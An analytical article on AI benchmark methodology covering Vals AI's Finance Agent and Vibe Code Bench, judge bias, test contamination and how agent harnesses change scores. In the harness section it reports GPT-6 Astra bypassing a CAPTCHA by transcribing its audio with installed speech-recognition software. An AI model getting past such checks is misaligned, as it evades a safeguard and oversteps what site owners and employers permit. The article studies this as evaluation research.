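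| Judge | GPT-5.2, most common of three verdicts | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | New jury |
| Best published score | 64.37% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 65.40% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 69.47% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) asks how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert who wrote it found two 10-Ks, added up three monthly figures from each and calculated a fall of 79%. For v2, Vals dropped the easier retrieval categories and wrote questions that draw on several documents, often with a crucial detail in a footnote. Vals now aims for questions at the level of a second- or third-year analyst at an investment bank.

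Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on v1.1 and 51.51% on v2. The model was the same, so the 12.9-point drop reflects the new test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 12.3 points and DeepSeek V4 by 16.3, so an undisclosed change to one company's model is an unlikely explanation. If the calculator and the price tool had any effect, they should have raised scores. The harder questions, tighter tolerances and dealbreakers must have outweighed any such gain, but Vals changed everything at once, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. Grading the same answers under both scoring rules would at least isolate the effect of the rules.

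Comparing the leading scores on the two boards understates how much models improved, because v2 is harder. The top score rose by only one point, from 64.37% in May to 65.40% in October, but on v2 the October leader is 13.9 points ahead of Opus 4.7. Likewise, GPT-6 Sol's 49.05% on v2 looks similar to o3's 48.3% on the first version, although GPT-6 Sol faced a much harder test.

The change from v2 to v2.1 had the opposite effect, and scores went up:

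| Model | Developer | v2 | v2.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 65.40% | 67.66% | +2.3 |
| Wonder Full | Meta | 59.06% | 67.58% | +8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58.59% | 67.85% | +9.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.54% | 60.4% | +6.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 52.03% | 61.8% | +9.8 |

Argon gained much less than the other models from v2 to v2.1, so the update changed the gaps between models as well as their scores. Argon led Opus 5.5 by 6.8 points on v2 and trails it by 0.2 on v2.1. Vals AI announced the update as "a new judge jury and revised questions and rubrics", and any of these could have caused the shift. A buyer who had chosen Argon for its clear lead in finance would have seen that lead disappear a few weeks later, though neither model had changed.

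In v1.1, Vals replaced the web search tool and the judge, rewrote the prompt, and put fixed dates into many questions that had referred to "the current year" or "the last three quarters". Finance experts recruited by AfterQuery, a data company, checked the questions. Vals reran every model from scratch, so the scores on the v1.1 board are at least comparable with each other.

On November 25, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the v2.1 board with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026). Eight models were within 2.3 points of the lead, including Inkling 2 Small, an inexpensive open-weight model with 67.5%. OpenAI's best model was GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.8%, ahead of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with 60.7%. If the test set still has 450 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, which the published error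 over three runs does not include. The order of those eight models is therefore weak evidence about which is best at financial analysis, but their lead over OpenAI's models is less likely to be due to chance.

### Public, licensed and private questions

Finance Agent v2 has 927 questions. Vals publishes 27 of them along with the harness code, licenses 450 to other companies, and keeps 450 private for the scores on its leaderboard.

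Anyone can train a model on the public questions or adjust a product until it gets them all right, so these questions offer no protection against contamination. Companies can also advertise their scores on them. Grosser (2026), in *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means*, reports a perfect score for the spreadsheet product Sourcetable, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.5. The top score on Vals's v1.1 board in May 2026 was lower, at 64.37%, so the 67% apparently comes from different questions or conditions. An outside company cannot run the private test itself, and a perfect score on questions it can study beforehand would not be comparable with a score on the board.

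Models may still remember the filings behind the private questions, since the filings are public and probably in most models' training data. This is a smaller problem on v2 than on a test of simple facts. A model may remember Netflix's revenue for a given year, but it is unlikely to have memorized the result of an unusual calculation across three companies' footnotes.

Developers could still use the licensed set to tune their models indirectly, because Vals gave all three sets the same mix of categories and difficulty. A developer could run its model on the 450 licensed questions, see which ones it got wrong, write thousands of similar questions and train the model on them until its score rose.

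Vals has openly offered one of its licensed sets for this purpose. Vals AI's *New Finance Agent Benchmark Released* advertised 340 private validation questions for CorpFin, an earlier Vals benchmark on credit agreements, which customers could use to "evaluate and improve" their own models. The terms for Finance Agent may be different. Li and colleagues mention limits on the number of test runs as a safeguard, but these do little against this kind of tuning because it requires no access to the test set.

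Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the model learns. Learning to check footnotes before using a figure makes it better at the job, which also benefits customers, but learning which extra observations Vals's graders usually want to see only raises its score. A score on the test set includes both kinds of improvement.

Specialized training can raise scores substantially. On the v2 board, Ling 3.0 Flash scored 30.31%, and Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, apparently a version adapted for finance, scored 54.93%. There is no evidence that its developer used Vals's questions, and the gain may be entirely genuine. But if training for a field can add nearly 25 points, a developer with 450 closely matched questions has a real advantage over one without them. The board doesn't show which developers have bought a licence.

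If a developer's model had memorized the licensed questions, it would score much higher on the licensed set than on the private set. Broader tuning would raise both scores, so comparing them would not reveal it. A separate benchmark such as Rogo's could help detect this tuning. A model that did very well on Finance Agent but poorly on other tests of financial research would warrant investigation.

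### Judges from the companies on the board

The v2 jury consists of GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. All three companies have models on the leaderboard. Two of the judges, Sonnet 4.6 (51.03%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (42.98%), are also on it, so each helped grade its own answers.

Researchers have found that the length, order and tone of answers can bias LLM judges. In tests on explanations of investment decisions, the ranking depended on the judge's model family, and judges marked down explanations that were correct but terse. A judge may therefore give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own family, even if nobody intended it to.

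Using judges from three companies limits how much one biased judge can change a score. Vals doesn't say how it combines their verdicts. If a majority decides each check, a biased judge changes the result only when the other two disagree. If Vals averages the verdicts, a judge that gives its own company's model 6 points too many adds 2 points to the score, before any effect of the dealbreaker rule. The rubric also helps, because checking whether an answer gives a ratio of 86.2% is less subjective than rating how good the answer is. Rogo's benchmark similarly uses yes-or-no criteria and averages the results from two judges, one from Google and one from Anthropic.

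A jury cannot correct a bias that all its members share, such as favoring long answers. The dealbreaker rule also makes some judging mistakes lower a score much more than others. In the invented example, a perfect answer loses 10% of its credit if the jury gets the last check wrong, and all of it if the jury gets the first check wrong. Vals's description of v2 includes no figures on how often the three judges agree with each other or with human experts, so the size of the problem is unknown.

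The v2 leaderboard is some evidence against a large bonus for models from the judges' own companies. Meta had no judge on the jury, yet its models took five of the first eight places. OpenAI had one, and its best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, came 25th. A small bias could still exist, since nobody knows what the ranking would be with perfect grading.

Argon's small gain on v2.1 could reflect such a bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have favoured Argon on v2, and the new jury may have removed that advantage while the revised questions raised all the models' scores. The bias would have to be specific to Google's judge, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had a judge from their own company on v2 and each gained more than 9 points. It is just as possible that Vals corrected faulty questions on which Argon had already matched the expected answer.

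Faults in the questions may affect scores more than the judges' bias toward particular models does. LLM judges agree with human experts more often when they could answer the question themselves and when the reference answer they receive is correct. The rubric supplies some of the information a judge lacks, but a mistake in it will skew all three judges' grades in the same way.

This could easily happen with the Centene question. Vals requires every question to have a single, unambiguous answer, and the answer that passed all the checks was that Centene owed no rebate on a company-wide basis. But US rules apply the minimum ratio plan by plan, and the same answer noted that Centene had recorded $294 million in rebates payable at the end of 2025. A "yes" on those grounds would be defensible but might still score zero.

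Vals could test for bias directly by having each judge grade the same saved answers separately, then comparing how each company's models score under each judge. Human experts could grade a sample of the answers, which would also help find questions where the rubric is wrong.

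## Vibe Code Bench: grading whole applications with an automated tester

Vibe Code Bench, which Vals released in November 2025, tests whether a model can build a complete web application from a plain-language description. An AI agent grades the application by clicking through it in a browser, whereas on Finance Agent, language models grade a written answer against a rubric. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means making software by telling an AI what you want instead of writing the code.

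### The task

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 application specifications. Fifty are public, and Vals bases its published scores on the other 50, which it keeps private. Of the 100, 24 are for personal applications such as a habit tracker, 45 for products that someone starting a business might build, and 31 for internal company tools such as a system for approving purchases. Language models drafted the specifications and tests, and product managers and software engineers corrected them. A specification should mention every feature that the tests check and nothing more.

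One published example, Zeeter, is a small social network. Members write posts of up to 280 characters, follow each other, like and comment on posts, and receive notifications. Guests can only read public posts.

The model works in a modified version of the open-source OpenHands harness, with a command line, a file editor and a browser. Vals also supplies three services:

- Supabase provides the database, user accounts and file storage.
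- Stripe, in test mode, handles payments without moving real money.
- MailHog catches the application's emails so that the model and the grader can read them.

Of the 100 applications, 28 need payments or email, which makes them much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model in the paper, averaged 71% on the test applications that needed neither and 30% on the seven that needed both.

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives the limit for each application as 5 hours or 1,000 turns. But Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, writes that Vals chose to limit only time, so that it could later test products whose turn counts aren't visible. The paper also mentions only the five-hour limit. Some models were still adding features when time ran out and scored zero, so Vals now warns models 30 minutes before the end. The limit probably matters little for the current leader,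 Claude Fable 5.2, which averages 41 minutes.

The prompt specifies the main tools, including React for the interface and Supabase for the database, and requires the application to start with a single command. Tran and colleagues say that without these rules, the applications varied too much to test consistently. A score therefore applies to this set of tools, and a model might do better or worse with another.

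### How the browser agent grades an application

Programmers usually check software with tests that call parts of the code by name. Vals can't write such tests in advance because each model organizes its code differently. Prescribing the names would have solved this, but Krishnan thought it would make the task too unlike a real user's request. The grader therefore ignores the code and uses the application as a person would:

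1. It starts the application. If the application doesn't load, it scores zero.
2. It opens a new browser session for each workflow, a sequence of steps that tests one feature. A browser agent carries out the steps and marks each one as passed or failed. The agent consists of an open-source program called Browser Use and a language model, which in the paper was Claude Sonnet 4.5.
3. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. Vals used this rule until November 23, 2026.
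4. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.
5. The benchmark score is the average over the 50 private applications.

The private set has 473 workflows with 5,136 steps, or about 11 steps each.

Zeeter has ten workflows. In one of them, the agent signs up, writes a post, edits it, deletes it, and checks that it is gone from both the feed and the member's profile. If the deleted post still appears on the profile, the agent marks seven of the eight steps (87.5%) as passed, so the workflow fails. If the other nine workflows pass, the application scores 90%.

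Another workflow checks whether members can sort their feed by "Newest" and "Trending". One member writes two posts and another likes the older one. In the last of ten steps, the agent checks that "Trending" puts the liked post first. If the option exists but doesn't change the order, nine of the ten steps still succeed, which meets the 90% threshold, so the workflow passes. If the other nine workflows also pass, the application scores 100%, even though sorting by "Trending" doesn't work.

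The results differ only because the second workflow is longer. Under the 90% rule, a workflow with fewer than ten steps passes only if every step succeeds, while one with 10 to 19 steps can pass with one failed step. Krishnan says Vals chose 90% because of how often human testers agreed with each other.

A single fault can also reduce an application's score to zero. All ten Zeeter workflows start by creating an account, so a broken sign-up page would make all of them fail. In the paper, 12.8% of the applications built by the top five models scored zero, compared with 73.2% for the bottom five. The better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their applications failed completely. When an application started but failed a workflow, the most common reason was a missing feature (46.7%), followed by problems with sign-up, login or user roles (20.4%).

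The grader doesn't assess security, code quality or visual design. Models are told to make the interface attractive, but they earn no points for doing so. Krishnan noticed that most applications from the Chinese Qwen and GLM models had no styling.

### How far graders agree

Vals tested the grader by comparing the verdicts of people and AI models on the same applications. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each build applications from the same six specifications, which gave 18 applications and 1,401 steps to check. Two of three external reviewers tested each application by hand. They practised on a sample question first, followed shared instructions, and didn't know which model had built the application or how anyone else had graded it. Four AI models then each graded every application once by controlling the browser agent.

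Agreement here means the share of steps on which two graders gave the same verdict:

| Grader | With each human reviewer | Average with reviewers | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0–87.5% | 86.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0–86.7% | 86.3% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7–86.4% | 84.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.8–48.0% | 36.1% | – |
| Human reviewers | 88.6–93.6% | – | 31.8–48.0% |

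The two Claude models agreed with each other on 87.8% of steps, and Gemini agreed with each of them on about 86%. Every pair with poor agreement included GPT-5.2. Agreement in the study ranged from 31.8%, between GPT-5.2 and one of the reviewers, to 93.6%, between two reviewers.

Two graders who tossed coins would agree about half the time, so GPT-5.2 must have had a systematic problem. It may have marked almost every step as failed. If the reviewers passed two-thirds of the steps, a grader that failed every step would agree with them on the remaining third. GPT-5.2 also cost only $0.09 per workflow, against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would make sense if it often stopped early. The paper doesn't report how many steps each grader passed, so this is a guess. GPT-5.2 used a browser 26 times per application on average in OpenHands, so the problem may lie in how it worked with Browser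 Use.

The same applications would probably have received very different scores if GPT-5.2 had been the only grader. Vals had good reason to choose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with human reviewers most often. It still disagreed with them on about one step in seven, while the reviewers disagreed with each other on between one step in 16 and one in nine. Some of the disagreements between Claude and the reviewers were probably human mistakes, since Krishnan found that the agent was often more persistent than people in looking for a feature.

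Small errors in grading steps can greatly affect whether workflows pass. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 2% of working steps, at random. A flawless eight-step workflow would pass only 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time, while a flawless eleven-step workflow would pass 98% of the time because the 90% rule allows it one failure.

If the grader makes the same mistakes on every model's applications, the scores will be wrong but the ranking may still be right. The ranking becomes unreliable if the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favours other Claude models, which is also a risk with Finance Agent's judges. The study included applications built by models from three companies, but the paper reports agreement only for all 18 applications together, so readers can't tell whether the grader favoured those built by Claude. This bias is less likely here than with written answers because most steps check something visible,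 such as whether a post has disappeared.

Vals also measured how much scores vary by chance. It graded the 18 saved applications five times each, and separately had each of the three models build the six applications five times. The standard errors were 1 to 3 points for regrading and 3.5 to 5 points for rebuilding. Gemini 3.1 Pro's saved applications averaged 37.6%, but its five new sets averaged 19.4%. Such chance differences should shrink over 50 applications, but a model's score still depends partly on luck because it attempts each application only once.

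### Self-testing and success

Across the paper's 16 models, those that used the browser more often while building tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.72, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it stayed at 0.72 after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model worked. They treat browser use as a sign that a model was testing its own work. The number of file edits had almost no correlation with the score (0.09).

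This correlation doesn't prove that testing raises scores. The prompt tells every model, in capital letters, to test its application before submitting it, and a more capable model may both follow that instruction more reliably and write better code. Better coding could also lead to more testing, because a model has to get its application running before it can click through it. Some browser use was for reading documentation rather than testing. With only 16 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.90.

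The paper attributes the gap between GPT-5.2 (53.5%) and GPT-5.2-Codex (37.9%) to self-testing, since GPT-5.2 used the browser nearly three times as often. But Vals ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2-Codex at "high". In a separate test on 20 applications, higher effort clearly raised GPT's scores, so effort may account for part of the gap.

In another test on 20 applications, Vals stopped three models from seeing images. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, while Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking scored about the same. Seeing the screen apparently helps some models. But models could still test their applications without images by reading the text on the page, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of self-testing. Vals could measure that effect by running the same model with and without permission to open its own application.

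### Version 1.1 and the rise from 62% to 94%

Vals released version 1.1 on February 24, 2026. Its specifications clarified how login should work and described some of the tested features more precisely. Each test workflow now specified which email address to use, so that two tests wouldn't try to register the same account. The browser agent became better at handling date pickers and waiting for pages to respond, and it received sample files to upload.

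Vals then ran every model again from scratch, because the models had built the existing applications from the old specifications. If Vals had only regraded those applications, one could have failed a test for lacking something that its specification never clearly requested.

GPT-5.3-Codex led the paper's results in March with 61.8%. Tran and colleagues give 58% as the best score in their conference summary. Claude Opus 4.6's 57.6% rounds to that figure, which probably predates the GPT-5.3-Codex result. Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.5% in July but ranked fourth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the lead in September with 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 93.77% on November 11.

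These scores are comparable, unlike those from different versions of Finance Agent, because they all come from version 1.1. When Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 90.44% in the autumn, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5's 11.39%, the same figure as in the paper. The models clearly improved at this task, though training on the 50 public specifications may also have contributed to the rise.

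The high scores are also some evidence of the grader's accuracy. Fable 5.2 failed 6.2% of workflows on average, so the grader wrongly failed at most that share. Wrongful failures must therefore be fairly rare on well-built applications, but wrongful passes could still be common.

### Separating the leading models

Even in March, the benchmark couldn't reliably rank the top two models. GPT-5.3-Codex led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.2 points, and each score had a standard error of more than 4 points. But the benchmark separated strong models from weak ones very well. Claude Opus 4.6 led MiniMax M2.5 by 42.7 points, compared with 2.8 points on SWE-bench.

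By November, at least seven models had scored between 90.26% and 93.77%, a range of 3.5 points, which is equivalent to less than two of the 50 applications. Vals described Claude Opus 5.5's 90.29% and Claude Fable 5's 90.35% as "within noise" of each other.

How Vals handles refusals can matter more than these gaps. When Claude Opus 5.5 refuses a request, Vals lets a fallback model take over, and older Claude models helped it this way on four of the 50 applications. Counting those four as failures would lower its score from 90.29% to 83.34%. Other models, including GPT-6 Sol, had no fallback.

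On November 23, Vals released version 1.1.1, which changed only the grading. Every step in a workflow now has to succeed, so the Zeeter application with the broken "Trending" option would lose credit for that workflow. Vals also gave the browser agent a newer model, corrected or removed faulty steps, and added a second AI judge that reviews each failure against screenshots and other evidence. The specifications hadn't changed, so this time Vals could regrade the existing applications:

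| Model | v1.1 | v1.1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.77% | 83.52% | −10.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.39% | 80.88% | −11.51 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.91% | 75.36% | −16.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.44% | 76.59% | −13.85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.35% | 75.30% | −15.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.29% | 78.49% | −11.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.26% | 78.73% | −11.53 |

Gemini 4 Argon ranked second when Vals first tested it in September, but it now ranks 14th based on the same applications. The old rule probably hid more small faults in its work than in Fable 5.2's, although the new browser agent may also have judged its applications differently. The second judge reviews only failures, so it can correct errors that lower a score but not errors that raise one.

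The stricter rule spread these seven models over 8.2 points instead of 3.5, but the order at the top is still uncertain. Vals AI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports a standard error of 3.7 points for that model's score of 80.5%, and scores near 80% on the new leaderboard probably have similar errors. If two models' results on the same applications have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of 3.7 points. A gap would then have to be about 7 points to be convincing. Fable 5.2 leads MiniMax-M4, in tenth place, by roughly that much, but it leads Claude Sonnet 5.5, in second, by only 2.6 points.

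The leading models differ more clearly in cost than in score. On December 3, Vals AI listed Fable 5.2 at $22.13 per application and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 79.48%, at $3.23. There is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much in this harness, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 builds better applications.

Vals has also released a harder benchmark, Vibe Code Bench 1-100, in which a model must make a long series of changes to a working application without breaking existing features. Claude Opus 5 led at its release with only 28.53%, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were both within a percentage point of it.

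## One model in several harnesses: GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others

Vals ran most models on Vibe Code Bench in OpenHands, but it also ran a few of them in coding agents that programmers use at work. As a result, the board for version 1.1 had more than one row for some models on November 11, 2026. Every row used the same private specifications and browser agent as grader, so a gap between two rows for one model must come from the harness, the settings or chance.

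| Model | OpenHands | Factory | Developer's own agent | Own agent minus OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69.85% | 67.39% | 58.19% (Codex) | −11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.72% | – | 77.48% (Claude Code) | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.48% | – | 55.77% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |

Factory is a coding agent from a company that doesn't build the models it runs. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher in Factory than in their own developers' agents, while Sonnet 4.6 scored lower. The costs differ much more than the scores. GPT 5.5 cost $16.66 per application in OpenHands and $3.63 in Codex.

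Vals AI has similar comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, where the shared harness is mini-SWE-agent. GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code.

### Gaps and standard errors

With only 50 private applications, a Vibe Code Bench score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 5 points. Vals AI's *GPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025), for example, gives that model 22.17% ± 3.84. If two scores each have an error of 4.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has an error of

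√(4.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.4 points

A 95% interval for each gap then extends about 12.5 points on either side. For GPT 5.5 in OpenHands and Codex, the interval runs from about −1 to 24, so it just includes zero. The other gaps between OpenHands and another harness are all smaller than one standard error. On this calculation, the board provides some evidence that GPT 5.5 did worse in Codex than in OpenHands, and almost none that the choice of harness affected the Claude models' scores.

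The calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the two runs as if they had used different applications. An application that needs payments and email is hard in any harness, and a habit tracker is easy in any harness. A paired analysis removes this shared difficulty by taking the difference on each application first. If the scores on application i are aᵢ and bᵢ, then

dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ and SE = SD(d) ÷ √n

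where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. An invented example with five applications shows how much this can help:

| Application | Harness A | Harness B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Average | 54% | 45% | 9 |

Harness A won on every application by a similar amount, so the paired standard error of its 9-point lead is only 1.9 points. An unpaired comparison would make the lead look meaningless, because each average has a standard error of about 15 points, which gives the difference an error of 21 points.

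If GPT 5.5's scores in the two harnesses have a correlation of 0.5 across applications, the error of the difference falls from 6.4 to 4.5 points and the interval becomes roughly 3 to 20, which would be fair evidence of a real gap. Vals must have each application's score and could publish the paired error, but the board lists only averages.

The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is stronger because it has 500 tasks. GPT 5.5 solved 413 in mini-SWE-agent and 382 in Codex. The gap is 6.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points even without pairing the results by task. Something about the Codex run lowered the score, though not necessarily Codex itself.

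### Reasoning effort and other confounds

The most obvious alternative explanation is reasoning effort. Vals AI's *GPT 5.5* lists the setting for its own runs as "xhigh". Codex defaults to "medium" for interactive work, according to a programmer's blog (Vaughan 2026, *GPT-5.5 Migration Cookbook*). The boards have no column for effort, so a reader can't tell whether Vals raised it in Codex. A lower setting would fit both the low cost and the shorter time. On SWE-bench, GPT 5.5 averaged 1 minute 49 seconds per task in Codex and just over 7 minutes in mini-SWE-agent.

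The Factory result complicates this explanation. GPT 5.5 worked for 6 minutes 50 seconds there, almost as long as in mini-SWE-agent, but solved one task fewer than in Codex. The failures don't clearly point to effort either. The Codex and mini-SWE-agent totals differ by 31 tasks, and tasks that would take a developer under an hour account for about 30 of them. On the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, GPT 5.5 solved half in both harnesses. Less reasoning would normally hurt most on hard problems, although 42 tasks are too few to rule out effort as the cause.

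More effort doesn't reliably raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Princeton's HAL, reports that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those comparisons used older models, and GPT models clearly improved with effort in Vals's own test on Vibe Code Bench.

The problem is worst for GPT 5.4, which also had rows for more than one harness. Vals ran these at different effort levels, so any gap between their scores could come from the harness, the effort level, or both.

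Claude Code may also differ from the other harnesses by using more than one model. The SWE-rebench team, which runs a coding leaderboard, hypothesizes that Claude Code's position there with an earlier Claude model may reflect its use of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for some actions. If the same happened in Vals's runs, the Claude Code rows show the combined results of several models, while the OpenHands rows show the results of one. That would also help explain why Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 per SWE-bench task in Claude Code and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent.

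Running GPT 5.5 in Codex at "xhigh" on the same 50 applications would settle much of this. But Vals has dropped the comparison between harnesses, at least for now, and all 53 entries on the version 1.1.1 leaderboard use OpenHands.

### How a harness changes a result

Logs from other experiments show what can go wrong between a model and a harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses that accept models from any company (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen). It also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Testing each pairing on three benchmarks made 66 configurations and 6,204 scored runs.

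Tool format caused some of the clearest failures. Kimi K3 often called the OpenHands file editor without a required argument. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions, and it stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them for this mistake. Only one of the stopped runs scored above zero. In one task, Kimi had finished designing its solution but made the same faulty call four times, and the run ended before it wrote any code. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

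A model can also call a tool that doesn't exist. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B in a harness called Goose and found 69 calls to unavailable tools. All but one were to "read" or "read_file". Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line, and other models did so.

Time limits on single commands matter because a model can react only to what the harness returns. On a task that involved moving text in an image, Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP without a quit command, so the program did not exit on its own. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the call never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no file. openJiuwen stopped the same kind of call after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the missing command, checked the image and passed the task in 11 minutes. The pass was partly luck, because the hung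 program had already saved the image.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle a reply that reaches the output limit. PI ended the run, while openJiuwen kept the unfinished reasoning and prompted the model to continue. Of the 100 runs that openJiuwen continued this way, 48 earned some credit.

A harness's rule for ending a run can change which behavior earns points. In three of the harnesses, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and stopped to ask the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there, and the model scored zero. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message to continue working, and the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and finished the task. That configuration received full marks, though many employers would forbid getting past a CAPTCHA this way.

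Harnesses use context management to keep a long conversation within the amount of text a model can take in. The harness Nanobot does this by shortening old material. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 Nanobot runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and in 38 of them Nanobot replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. In one repair task, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source and did not edit the solution until request 46.

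A harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. Under the instructions for one benchmark in HAL, an agent should return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then wrote out why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as an answer.

Training determines how well a model copes with different harnesses. Li and colleagues cite Polar, an experiment that trained one model by reinforcement learning inside several unmodified harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own harness, and 22.6 points in Codex, probably because it had much more left to learn about Codex.

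### The size of the effect

Harness-Bench has the largest matched comparison. Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness* describes the first version, which had 106 tasks, eight models and six harnesses. Yao and colleagues have since expanded it to 300 office and software tasks, ten models and seven harnesses. They left three of the models out of the 26 tasks with images and ran every other combination once, for a total of 20,454 runs, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 150 turns. A program checks the files the agent leaves behind. Each task has three to seven weighted parts, and a part counts towards the score only if every check in it passes. The whole score is zero if the agent tampered with protected material, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action.

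On the 274 tasks without images, nine of the ten models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between their best and worst harness. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, varied by 39.2 points, from 65.1% in OpenCode to 25.9% in Goose. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less.

Averaging over models removes much of that variation. For the eight models that Yao and colleagues called through the model developers' services, six of the seven harnesses had average scores within 1.4 points of each other, and Nanobot was about 3 points below the lowest of them. The models' averages ranged from 65.8% to 70.7%. No harness was much better than the rest, but some pairs of model and harness worked badly together.

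If a board had run every model in just one of these harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol would have come first with six of the seven choices. But Kimi K3 came third in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code, so a buyer who read only the Claude Code results would have had no reason to consider it.

Giving each model the harness that worked best for it on some of the tasks changed the average score on the other tasks by at most 0.14 points, compared with using one harness for all models. It raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points. GLM-5.3 completed 22.3% of tasks perfectly in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode. A gap that size on 274 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was picked as the largest of many, so it overstates the real difference.

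The leader is less stable when two models are close. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general tasks for agents that work in a terminal:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 65.2% | 61.0% | +4.2 |
| openJiuwen | 65.4% | 66.4% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 58.8% | 64.3% | −5.5 |
| PI | 58.2% | 65.4% | −7.2 |
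| Each model in its native agent | 68.9% | 63.7% | +5.2 |

Each score comes from one run and has a standard error of up to 4.4 points, so none of these leads is reliable by itself. The margins were much wider on Terminal-Bench, where a tester would have recommended Claude after running only OpenHands but GPT after running only PI.

The native agents didn't have a consistent advantage. Claude Code was Opus 5's best harness on TUA-Bench and on ALE-CLI, a set of professional tasks, but GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex. In Harness-Bench, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses for all three GPT-5.6 models on the tasks without images. On the 26 tasks with images, it ranked first for two of the models and second for the third.

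The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports evidence in the other direction. GPT models scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, which gives them only a command line. The gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 in Terminus-2, above the 53.4 Anthropic had reported.

For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. They compared harnesses built for one benchmark with a general one. The specialized harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general one was cheaper in 20 of the 24. The CORE-Bench result would not be very surprising by chance, but the SWE-bench result would be.

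A specialized harness can also become outdated, as CORE-Bench's did when Claude Code overtook it. Princeton University lists Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code as 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual grading.

### FrontierHarness and its 30 trials

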